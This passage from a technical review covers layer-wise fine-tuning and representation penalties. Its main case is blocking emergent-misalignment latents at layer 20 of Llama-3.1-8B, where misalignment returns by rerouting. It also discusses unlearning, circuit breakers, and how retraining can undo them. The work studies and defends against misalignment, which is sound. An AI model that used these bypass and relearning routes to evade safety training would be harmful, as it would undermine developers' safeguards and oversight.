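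Billa interprets a surviving slope as a sign that the model's representations are organised by depth. A simpler explanation is that changes add up along the network, which equal steps do not prevent. The collapses are also hard to interpret, because contrastive training sends almost no gradient to the early layers of models that predict the next token, so the equal-step control enlarges updates that are mostly noise. The control also increased the total change. In BERT-base, masked-word training moved the states at 10% of depth by 0.292 with equal steps and by 0.066 without them.

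### Instruction tuning changes the last layers most

Billa's training objectives did not include instruction tuning, which is closer to what developers do with a finished model. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 through most of the network and by more than 12 at the last layer. Some of that jump is probably due to the size of the hidden states, which also rises steeply in the last fifth of the layers.

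Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models themselves and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change rose from about 0.05 in early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Weight changes do not accumulate from layer to layer, so this is better evidence that training changed the late layers more, although the measurements are not adjusted for the size of the weights.

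Training the layers that changed most was less useful than training some of the others. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five segments and put LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly the same. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained only its second segment and 28% when they trained all five. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they trained only its last segment and 19% when they trained all five. A penalty on the middle layers could therefore block much useful learning, even though these layers usually change little.

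### What the measures of change register

CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same set of texts. For each model, one subtracts the average hidden state and computes the dot product K(i,j) between the states of every pair of texts i and j. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables:

```
CKA = Σ K(i,j)·K′(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² · Σ K′(i,j)² )
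```

It equals 1 when the tables differ by at most a constant factor. Procrustes distance also first subtracts the average and adjusts for overall size. It then rotates one model's states to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, from 0 to √2. Ordinary cosine similarity compares each text's state before and after training without any fitting.

Another approach is to train a probe on the original model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. If the old probe fails but a newly trained one works, the information is still there in a different form. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, describe how this can happen in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its features with those of the class names. If fine-tuning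 changes only the image half, the image features may no longer line up with the class names, even though a new linear classifier could still separate the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore measure forgetting with probes retrained after fine-tuning.

The measures react differently to the same change:

| Change to the hidden states | CKA | Procrustes distance | Cosine similarity | Old linear probe | New linear probe |
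|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to all | 1 | 0 | Can fall | All scores shift equally | Works as before |
| Rotation | 1 | 0 | Can fall | Can fail | Works as before |
| All doubled in length | 1 | 0 | 1 | Scores are spread wider | Works as before |
| Small change in one weak direction | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 | Can fail if it reads that direction | Depends on what remains |

None of them accounts for how much each direction affects the output. A large internal change can leave the output unchanged if later layers don't use the directions involved or change to match, as in the rotated Llama described earlier. A change that looks small in an average over 4,096 coordinates can still alter the output. If the two leading tokens have logits of 10.0 and 9.9, raising the second by 0.2 makes it the most likely token.

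One model's weights can also change more than another's while its hidden states change less. Mukhoti and colleagues compared a penalty on changes in CLIP's weights with one on changes in its features. With the feature penalty, the weights moved further from their original values, but the features stayed closer to theirs.

### Anchoring layer 5 of a six-layer network

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested what happens when fine-tuning has to keep a late layer near its original state. They trained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The training texts identified 5,175 cities only by ID number and stated distances, angles and other relations among them.

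Fine-tuning then taught the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The main test mixed the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, so guessing scored 6% and always giving the most common angle scored 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median model scored 89% on new examples of the trained kind, but the models' best scores on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

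The anchor is a penalty on the squared distance between the layer-5 states and those of the pretrained model:

```
loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖h(5) − pretrained h(5)‖²
```

Yang and Park applied the penalty at several strengths to four seeds that had scored 10% to 23% on mixed groups after ordinary fine-tuning. Two improved to between 30% and 40%, and the other two stayed near chance. One of the successful seeds had passed 40% during ordinary fine-tuning and then lost most of that ability, so the penalty seems to have protected something the model could already learn. In the two failures, the pretrained states apparently contained too little that the model could use.

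Forgetting decreased for only one of the four seeds, the one that had once passed 40%. Its error on the original distance task fell from 435 to 183 map units without further training on that task. Forgetting was as severe as before for the other three, including the other seed that had improved on angles.

This could mean that layer 6 and the output layer changed and no longer computed distances correctly. But the penalty covers only the fine-tuning texts, so the layer-5 states for distance questions may also have changed. Passing the original layer-5 states for those questions through the trained layer 6 would distinguish the two explanations. Yang and Park did not measure how much the weights of layer 6 and the output layer changed under the penalty. In ordinary fine-tuning, those weights changed about equally in good and bad seeds.

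A second version of the penalty, run on all 278 models, resets its target to the current model at intervals, so it limits how fast layer 5 can change but not how far it can end up from the original. Even so, many models could no longer learn their training examples, and accuracy on those examples ranged from 10% to 86%. Layer 6 and the output layer were free to change throughout, so the penalty would have made little difference if they could have learned the task from nearly unchanged layer-5 states. Later layers apparently have difficulty working around the penalty when only one layer is left before the output, at least for this task and length of training.

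Holding layer 5 to its original state was not always better. For two seeds that generalised well, the resetting version ended at 31% to 35%, ordinary fine-tuning at 25% to 27%, and the fixed version at 17% to 28%.

Yang and Park also used a penalty to pull the layer-5 states of two poor models towards those of a good one, first on the pretraining texts and then during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 10% to 28% in one model and from 8% to 27% in the other. Training the same models to copy the good model's output probabilities brought their outputs closer to the good model's but left both at 7% accuracy. When Yang and Park dropped the layer-5 penalty before fine-tuning, one model reached 20% and then fell to 13%, so the new states apparently did not last without the penalty.

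### Which layer to anchor in a language model

The city models leave only one layer after the anchor. Yang and Park varied its position in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, as a control for a similar copying experiment. They fine-tuned two weak seeds on facts about invented people and tested questions that required combining two facts, such as the country in which a person's city lies. The table shows accuracy when they anchored each model to its own original states, with the range over three penalty strengths:

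| Anchored layer | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| 16 | 35.5–37.0% | 42.3–46.7% |
| 20 | 34.4–39.1% | 31.4–36.7% |
| 22 | 38.9–41.7% | 30.8–36.1% |

For the second seed, anchoring layer 16 improved accuracy and anchoring the later layers slightly reduced it, as one would expect if a late anchor leaves too little of the network free to learn. But the first seed did best with the latest anchor, and two seeds are too few to tell whether late anchoring hurts. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the free layers changed, and Yang and Park don't report that separately for these runs.

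Copying a better model's states worked only at late layers. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, copying at layer 10 raised accuracy to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for anchoring that layer to the model's own states. At layer 2, copying added nothing beyond the benefit of anchoring. Either the useful difference between the seeds arises later in the network, or the ten unconstrained layers after layer 2 were enough to lose the benefit of better early states.

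Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, compared the effects of anchoring different layers of BERT-large, another 24-layer model. Their method, REPINA, penalises the squared distance between one layer's states during fine-tuning and its pretrained states. Anchoring layer 5, 10 or 20 gave better task performance than anchoring the last layer. Layer 5 worked best with small training sets and layer 20 with large ones.

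Small training sets carry the greatest risk of overfitting, so one might expect them to need a stricter constraint, such as an anchor at layer 20, which leaves only four later layers free, rather than one at layer 5, which leaves 19. Razdaibiedina and colleagues compared anchor layers by task performance, which doesn't separate change before the anchor from change after it. The comparison may also partly reflect the strength of the penalty, because the same coefficient can have a different effect at each layer.

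The anchored models scored 4.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on average over six of the 13 datasets. Most of that gain came from a single science dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.6% and REPINA 93.7%. Over the other five, the average gain was about 0.7 points. A simple penalty on weight changes reached 94.0% on the science dataset, so the gain there was large because ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, not because of anything specific to anchoring hidden states.

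Razdaibiedina and colleagues also tried a looser anchor, which lets the hidden states change as long as a small trained network can convert them back to the originals. It did slightly better on average than the strict version. If fine-tuning rotated the hidden states, for example, the penalty would stay small because the conversion network could undo the rotation, but a probe fitted to the original states could fail.

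### Anchoring an image model at one point or several

Mukhoti and colleagues anchored CLIP at five points spread through the image half of the model. Their penalty, LDIFS, scales the features at each point to unit length, joins them into one vector, and adds that vector's squared distance from the original model's vector to the training loss. They fine-tuned on ten image datasets in turn and measured forgetting on the others. After ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, probe accuracy on eight other datasets fell by an average of 8.7 points. With the penalty, it fell by 0.3 points, and accuracy on the house numbers was 97.0%, compared with 97.5% without the penalty.

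When they trained on satellite images, anchoring only the last layer retained much less of the model's ability on other datasets than anchoring all five points. The layers after the anchor can't explain this, because only the classifier follows the final features. A penalty on those features affects the weights of every layer in the image model but constrains only their combined result, so earlier layers can change in ways that cancel out on satellite images but not on other pictures. With more anchors, each block between two of them has to turn roughly the same input into the same output as before fine-tuning, which leaves less room for such cancelling. The five-point penalty may also have been stronger, and the comparison covers only one training dataset.

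Mukhoti and colleagues applied the full penalty only to satellite images, but it also kept the features close to the originals on images of traffic signs and everyday objects. Their distance measure combines all five points and their probes use only the final features, so neither measures separately what changed after a given anchor.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, anchored only the final features of another version of CLIP while training it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. To see what changed, they applied an SAE trained on the original model to each fine-tuned version. They report how much of the variation in the features the SAE failed to reconstruct, and how many of the original latents remained active:

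| | ImageNet accuracy | CKA with original | Variation unexplained by the SAE | Latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Final features anchored | 82.8% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The anchored model gained 14.5 points of accuracy. It also did better than the original on four altered versions of ImageNet, whereas ordinary fine-tuning did slightly worse on average. CKA showed no change to two decimal places, yet a third of the active latents were different. Some of this change may be minor, because this kind of SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, so a slight shift near the cutoff can replace one with another.

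Morelli and colleagues also replaced the distance penalty with one that acts on the SAE's latents. It discourages activating latents that were inactive in the original model, and any movement that the SAE can't represent. The penalty on misalignment features at layer 20 has no term for movement outside what its SAE can represent. With the latent penalty, CLIP kept 78% of the latents and reached 82.9% on ImageNet, so the closer control over latents did not reduce accuracy.

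In both versions, training also updated the linear classifier that turns the final features into classes, the only part of the network after the anchor. All of these measures of change describe only the features, so they do not show how much of the 14.5-point gain came from small changes in the features and how much came from the classifier learning to use nearly the same features better.

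## A direct test: blocking misalignment features at layer 20

The anchoring experiments on city models, BERT and CLIP measured accuracy and forgetting. In their ICML 2026 paper, Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead suppressed a harmful behaviour and checked whether it came back, and through which layers. Their penalty on 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prevented most emergent misalignment during one epoch (one pass through the training data). The misalignment returned with longer training, and they ran several tests to find out whether the later layers were responsible.

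### Choosing 20 latents out of 131,000

The search compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran both models on 44 prompts designed to bring out harmful behaviour such as deception, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens. They kept the 250 latents whose averages rose most in the fine-tuned copy and the 250 whose averages fell most.

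Many latents shift during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so the researchers used steering to test whether each of the 500 could induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the fine-tuned copy. Each latent's score adds the two effects:

```
score = rise in misaligned answers when steering the original model
      + fall in misaligned answers when steering the fine-tuned copy
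```

The researchers tested the best 40 rising latents and the best 40 falling ones in a further round. For each latent, they increased the steering strength in small steps and used the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent could appear to repair the model just by making it write nonsense. Of the latents that could both induce and repair misalignment, the researchers kept the 20 that repaired it most.

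The steering tests were necessary because a penalty on 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and a penalty on the 20 latents with the largest shifts reduced it only partly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in four models including the same Llama, the size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment would result from steering along it.

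### The penalty and its strength

The full penalty is the sum of the one-sided squared terms given earlier over the 20 latents, averaged over the answer tokens. The training loss is the task loss plus λ times this penalty.

The useful values of λ are large, from about 1,000 to 100,000, because the latents move so little. In the search, an average shift of 0.042 was enough to qualify a latent for extra testing. If a latent exceeds its original value by 0.04 at every answer token, the squared excess is 0.0016, and a λ of 1,000 adds 1.6 to the loss.

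The direction in which each latent moves also matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled which latents counted as rising and which as falling, the penalty suppressed much less misalignment. Penalising only the rising latents, or only the falling ones, was also less effective than penalising both.

### Results after one epoch

The test is demanding because the model is supposed to learn to give bad financial advice and still behave well on everything else. The researchers measured misalignment on 29 prompts not used in the search. Two other language models rated the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The judges had a separate label for incoherent answers, which also covered absurd and off-topic ones.

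| Layers trained | λ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0 | 40% | Very few |
| All 32 | 1,000 | 21% | Very few |
| All 32 | 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |
| 1 to 20 only | 0 | 38% | Very few |
| 1 to 20 only | Up to 50,000 | Down to 3% | About the same as without the penalty |

The original model gave no misaligned answers on these prompts. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the fine-tuned model gave bad financial advice about as reliably as it did without the penalty, but misalignment elsewhere fell by almost half.

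Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained the model on other kinds of bad data, such as incorrect legal advice or code with security holes. On average over six subjects, a λ of 13,000 removed 93% of the misalignment. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success at the trained task fell by about 4% of its former level. A KL penalty on the output gave a worse trade-off between misalignment and the trained task. Latents found with health advice also reduced misalignment after financial training, so they seem to represent something that these kinds of training share.

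*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives an example from Betley and colleagues, whose GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. The rates in the table are therefore best compared with one another, not with those from other papers.

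Even in one epoch, some results suggested that the 20 latents did not account for all of the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20 and saw misalignment drop sharply once the set reached about 13. They then penalised only the three latents they had added to go from 10 to 13, and this had little effect. One explanation is that the latents can partly substitute for one another, so blocking ten of them leaves enough others to produce the behaviour. That would be a mild form of rerouting within the layer.

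### Freezing the later layers for one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the one-epoch runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so that these layers could not learn to work around the penalty. The trade-off improved markedly, as the last two rows of the table show.

With no penalty, training only layers 1 to 20 produced 38% misalignment, compared with 40% when every layer could change. So changes to these layers alone can produce nearly all of the misalignment. Emergent misalignment in this model evidently doesn't depend on changes to the last layers, even though Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning often changes those layers most.

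With a strong penalty, freezing the later layers mainly improved the quality of the answers. The lowest misalignment rates were almost the same with and without freezing (3% and 2.8%), but without freezing, 12% of answers were incoherent. If the later layers had been recovering the blocked behaviour, we would expect more misaligned answers in the unfrozen runs at high λ. The later layers may instead have adapted to the unusual hidden states that a strong penalty produces on financial texts, and then worked badly on other prompts.

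It's also possible that freezing helps simply because fewer weights can change. A run with the same number of trainable weights spread over all 32 layers would distinguish between these explanations. For now, the one-epoch result is a good reason to freeze the later layers but weak evidence that they were bypassing the penalty.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. These runs used a constant learning rate, set at half the starting rate of the one-epoch runs, where the rate declined to zero, so the total change in the first epoch was roughly comparable. They studied one checkpoint in detail, trained on all layers for two epochs with λ = 3,000. It gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, not far below the 40% after one epoch with no penalty.

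A developer might avoid this by stopping training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), early stopping usually avoided emergent misalignment altogether and kept more than 90% of the performance on the trained task. But misalignment from bad medical advice appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Bad financial advice is similar and caused 40% misalignment within one epoch, so early stopping alone would probably not have been enough here, though it might be if combined with the penalty.

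The researchers considered three explanations for the return, any of which could hold together with the others.

One possible explanation is that the SAE no longer fits the model. The penalty uses latents from a fixed SAE, while fine-tuning changes the hidden states. If the original 20 latents came to represent something else, constraining them would no longer block the same behaviour.

Another is incomplete coverage at layer 20. Layers 1 to 20 may learn to send the same signal through other latents at that layer, or through the part of the hidden state that the SAE doesn't capture.

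The remaining explanation is downstream bypass, in which layers 21 to 32 learn to produce the behaviour from layer-20 hidden states where the penalty has suppressed the misalignment features.

### Does the SAE still fit?

To check the fit, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt the layer-20 states during the two epochs, and found that the accuracy stayed stable. They also cite earlier work in which SAE features usually kept their function when a base model became a chat model. They consider a change in the features the less likely explanation, but call their own measurement a light check.

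The reconstruction error is a fairly weak check. It does count against large changes, because a general rotation of the hidden states would have made the reconstruction worse. But the error is an average over all directions, so a change in the few that matter for misalignment would hardly affect it. A latent could also keep the same direction at layer 20 while the later layers changed their response to it.

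A more direct check would be to steer the re-emerged checkpoint along the original 20 latents and see whether they still induce and repair misalignment. The researchers later compared steering scores, but they reused the first search's scores for the original latents, so the comparison doesn't test this.

### Are changes in the later layers needed?

To test downstream bypass, the researchers repeated the longer training with layers 21 to 32 frozen and the same large values of λ. Misalignment still returned. Downstream drift was zero, so all of the misalignment had to come through the hidden states at layer 20. This rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, that misalignment can return only if the later layers change.

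But freezing blocks one route and shows only that the other is sufficient, so a model with both available might still use both. To examine such a model, Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied activation patching to the checkpoint with 32% misalignment as it generated its answers. Every layer of that checkpoint had been free to change during training.

For each answer token, the researchers ran the original model on the same text so far and copied its layer-20 state for that token into the re-emerged model. Layers 21 to 32 of the re-emerged model then used this state to help choose the next token. With this patch, the model gave no misaligned or incoherent answers and refused 2% of the time. Downstream drift, one of the two parts of a change described earlier, therefore produced no misaligned answers when the later layers received the original model's states for the answer tokens.

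The prompt tokens kept the re-emerged model's states throughout, so those states were not enough to cause misalignment by themselves either. It is somewhat surprising that the misalignment disappeared completely, because Loos and Eberle found that much of the effect of bad medical advice came through the last token of the prompt. However, they studied other models and divided the computation differently.

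There are four ways to combine the two models' halves:

| Layer-20 states of answer tokens | Layers 21 to 32 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0% |
| Re-emerged | Re-emerged | About 32% |
| Original | Re-emerged | 0% |
| Re-emerged | Original | Not tested |

Without the missing combination, we can't tell whether changes in the later layers contributed to the misalignment. Suppose layers 1 to 20 had learned to produce a new signal, and layers 21 to 32 had learned to turn it into harmful answers. Patching in the original states would remove the signal and therefore the misalignment, as observed, even though the changes in the later layers mattered. Putting the re-emerged states into the original later layers would show how much of the 32% survives without those changes. The frozen runs come close to this test and show that misalignment can re-emerge without changes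 to the later layers, but they are separately trained models whose earlier layers had to work with the original later layers from the start.

The patch is also a strong intervention because it replaces all 4,096 numbers of the state, and by layer 20 the original model has done much of the computation that determines what it writes. Patching every token keeps the text close to what the original model would have written, and a harmless beginning makes a harmless continuation more likely. If the later layers make a small contribution to misalignment, it might show up only after an answer has started to go wrong. With 29 prompts, the test could also miss rare failures.

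Patching the answer tokens at other layers would have helped locate where the misalignment signal arises. For example, if original states at layer 10 removed the misalignment just as completely, then layers 11 to 20 of the re-emerged model could not rebuild it either, and the signal would have to arise earlier. The researchers did patch every layer in turn, but they replaced only the prompt tokens' states and then let the re-emerged model write freely. Patches before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later.

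Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this weak but consistent evidence that the upstream layers are responsible. It is weak partly because an early patch can affect attention in more layers than a late one. Replacing the prompt's states after layer 5 can affect attention in layers 6 to 32, while replacing them after layer 30 affects it only in layers 31 and 32. A late patch would therefore tend to look ineffective even if the later layers contributed a lot.

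### Other directions at layer 20

If the behaviour doesn't require changes to the later layers, whatever produces it must be able to pass through layer 20 despite the penalty. The penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer training, so training had not simply reactivated the 20 latents and let the penalty grow.

A near-zero penalty doesn't quite prove that the latents stayed still. Small movements have very small squares, as the example above showed, so the penalty is best judged against the value it would reach in a run with λ = 0. The penalty is also computed on the financial training texts, while the 32% comes from unrelated prompts. The 20 latents might stay in place on the training texts and still rise on those prompts. In that case the protection would have failed to generalise, and the model wouldn't have found another route. Measuring the original latents on the 29 test prompts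 would be a simple check.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found more direct evidence for rerouting when they repeated the search, this time comparing the original model with the re-emerged checkpoint. The 20 most promising latents had an average score of 14%, compared with 24% for the first set. So layer 20 still contained directions that could control misalignment, although they were weaker on average.

The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because half of the score measures how much steering can reduce misalignment, and the re-emerged model was less misaligned to begin with. This half is also more relevant, because it tests whether the re-emerged model relies on a direction. The other half, which measures misalignment induced in the original model, only shows that the direction can cause the behaviour.

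The researchers then repeated the longer training with a combined set of 100 latents from the original model's search and the new one. Misalignment was lower at every epoch and penalty strength they compared, but the larger set only partly restored the protection.

This supports the incomplete-coverage explanation, but the larger set differs from the original in both size and origin. In one-epoch runs with 15 different sets, the number of latents mattered much more than which search they came from, so blocking 100 latents from the financial search alone might have worked as well. The result shows that covering more of layer 20 helps, but not that the model had moved its signal to the newly found latents in particular.

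*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they show. The 32% that came back might therefore consist of somewhat different behaviours from the original 40%. If so, part of the return would be a new problem that the first 20 latents never controlled, rather than the old problem returning by another route.

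### Moving the penalty to the last layer

Another way to prevent downstream bypass is to apply the penalty at a layer with almost nothing after it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure at layer 32, using latents from an SAE for that layer. Suppression was much weaker than at layer 20, both in one epoch and in longer training.

Only the final rescaling step and the output matrix come after layer 32, and the LoRA additions did not change either of them. Downstream drift was therefore impossible, as in the frozen runs, so bypass can't explain the poor result. The cause must be the latents themselves or how much of the layer they covered.

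The SAE is an obvious possible cause because it was trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, while the experiment used the chat version. Its latents may have described the chat model's hidden states less accurately, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the mismatch slight.

Depth could matter too. A latent in the middle of the network may represent something like a harmful character, which can influence many different answers. By the last layer, the hidden state has to favour particular tokens, and the same harmful attitude may lead to different tokens on every prompt. Twenty latents at that layer would then cover only a small part of the behaviour.

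Vetter and colleagues offer some support for this. In their models, features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were clearest in the middle layers they examined, while later layers contained more features related to the structure of the output. Every feature that caused misalignment when they steered along it came from a middle layer, but they steered mainly in those layers, and in Llama they looked no further than layer 15 of 32. The layer-32 result is thus a reason not to assume that the latest possible layer is the safest place for a penalty. It doesn't show that late penalties fail in general, since a matching SAE or a larger set of latents might do better.

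### If the penalty covered all of layer 20

The frozen runs show that misalignment could return without any change after layer 20, and the patching makes it unlikely that changes there caused most of the misalignment that returned in the ordinary run. In both cases the penalty covered 20 of about 131,000 latents, so layers 1 to 20 could learn to send the signal along directions the penalty did not cover. The original later layers already responded to that signal, so they had little need to learn a new way of producing the behaviour.

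Wider coverage would change this, because it would leave more of the task for layers 21 to 32 to learn. At full coverage, layer 20 would keep its original state on the training texts. The later layers would then have to learn the bad financial advice by themselves, if they could learn it at all, and might become broadly misaligned as they did. The second layer of the small two-weight network also learned its whole task by itself.

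This may be harder in real models. In Yang and Park's experiment, a strict penalty at layer 5 of 6 made many models fail even at their training task, although layer 6 was free to change. Llama has 12 layers after layer 20, which leaves much more room. Freezing layers 1 to 20 and training only layers 21 to 32 on the financial advice would test the extreme case. If such a model became misaligned on other subjects, no penalty at layer 20 could be sufficient while the later layers were free to train. The patched checkpoint can't replace this experiment because its later layers trained alongside earlier layers that already carried the signal.

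Wider coverage also has drawbacks before it reaches that extreme. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking larger sets of latents tended to reduce misalignment further but eventually made the model worse at its trained task. Combining a large set with a large λ could also destabilise training. Their best trade-off came from blocking 42 latents, which removed more than 95% of the misalignment over six subjects in one epoch and improved performance on the trained task. Nadaf intervened more broadly, removing a whole subspace at three layers of a Qwen model throughout training. This eliminated misalignment but also the behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

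How a method constrains a direction can matter as much as which directions it constrains. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, steered a Qwen2.5 model away from a misalignment direction while training all of its weights on bad medical advice. The steering raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, a result that held across three random seeds. Steering by the same amount along random directions didn't raise the rate.

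As Nadaf summarises their explanation, the steering pushes the model below its normal value along that direction, and training compensates by pushing back. This is the reverse of preventive steering. The penalty at layer 20 does not push constantly in this way, because it is zero as long as the latents stay at their original values. A developer who replaced the penalty with a steering vector of the opposite sign, expecting the same protection from a simpler method, could get a more misaligned model than ordinary fine-tuning would produce.

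## Constraining several layers or freezing the later ones

In their main runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu left training free to change the weights of layers 21 to 32 and every direction at layer 20 outside their 20 latents. Misalignment still returned when they froze the later layers. Some other researchers train only the layers up to the constrained one but act on the whole hidden state there, and others constrain several layers or all of them.

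### Unlearning with a loss at one layer

Unlearning is training that aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, along with a method for lowering a model's score on them. Researchers usually call the method representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), though one version of the paper calls it CUT. Its loss ignores the model's answers and uses only the hidden states h at one layer:

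```
loss = ‖h − target‖² on hazardous texts
     + α · ‖h − original h‖² on ordinary texts
```

In CUT, the target is the original state plus a multiple of a "novice" direction. This direction is the difference between the states for a prompt that calls the model a novice at a subject and one that calls it an expert. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of RMU in which the target is a long vector in a fixed random direction.

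When the loss is at layer ℓ, Li and colleagues update only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. They found this sufficient, and it saved enough memory for them to apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for CUT. Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests.

| | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
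| Hazardous computer security | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

The answers change because the layers after ℓ still compute the same function, which the original training fitted to the states that text normally produces. Hazardous text now produces a state far from those, which the later layers turn into a wrong answer or gibberish. Ordinary text still produces nearly its usual state, and so nearly its usual answer.

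Freezing the later layers has no downside here, because a loss at layer ℓ gives their weights zero gradient anyway. The layer-20 penalty was different because it competed with a task loss that was training the later layers at the same time.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models. The probes scored only slightly above chance, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the method does more than hide the knowledge. The result is uninformative for layers before ℓ − 2, because unlearning left those layers unchanged and a probe there would do equally badly on the original model.

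The method removed too much knowledge from neighbouring subjects. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while scores on college biology and computer science held up. The ordinary texts came from Wikipedia, so they did little to help the model distinguish hazardous virology from harmless virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) argues that such methods should choose which features to disturb, because the knowledge to remove overlaps with other knowledge in the hidden states.

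### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues applied a similar idea to harmful answers. Their main method, representation rerouting, turns the hidden states on harmful texts away from their original direction and holds the states on ordinary texts in place:

```
harmful texts:   max(0, cosine similarity of h and original h)
ordinary texts:  ‖h − original h‖
```

They used two 32-layer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and applied these losses at layers 10 and 20, counting from 0. They added LoRA matrices to layers 0 to 20 and left the last 11 layers unchanged. Layers 11 to 20 therefore learn only from the loss at layer 20, while earlier layers learn from both.

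Circuit breakers reduced how often the chat version of Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. When the attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, compliance fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of steering at ten middle layers fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. The model's conversation score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

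For a model that also takes images, Zou and colleagues put the loss at layer 16 and trained only layers 14 to 16, the same three-layer pattern as in RMU. Under an attack that altered the image, compliance fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. They did not compare one constrained layer with two on the same model, so the results don't show whether the loss at layer 10 adds anything to the one at layer 20.

A new state can keep part of the original even when the cosine similarity between them is zero. Suppose the original state is (1, 1) and the new one is (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but a later layer that reads only the first coordinate receives the same value as before. The method works when the state changes enough along the directions that the later layers need for harmful text, and the loss doesn't guarantee that.

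The loss also doesn't constrain the length of the state. On one harmful answer, the trained Llama's states began to diverge from the original ones at layer 10, and they often became much longer. The extra length may add to the effect, because an update of a given size from a later layer changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so fixed later layers are less able to correct the state.

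### Why later training can undo the change

None of the attacks on circuit breakers retrained the model. Li and colleagues say that CUT does not prevent people with access to a model's weights from teaching it the hazardous knowledge again. The later layers stay frozen only during the developer's training, and whoever trains the model next can update any layer.

The earlier two-weight network shows how little that person may have to change. It computes y = (1 + b) · a · x, starting with a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose a developer unlearns the behaviour y = x by moving a to −1 with b frozen, which makes the output −x. An attacker can then restore y = x by training only b, from 0 to −2, while the hidden state a · x stays at −x, where the developer put it.

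Setting a to 0 is a stronger defence, because the hidden state is then zero for every input and no value of b can help. But an attacker who also trains a can still recover. With the loss (a(1 + b) − 1)², the gradient for a is −2, so a starts to rise. Information erased from the hidden states is still in the input, so the upstream layers can learn to pass it on again.

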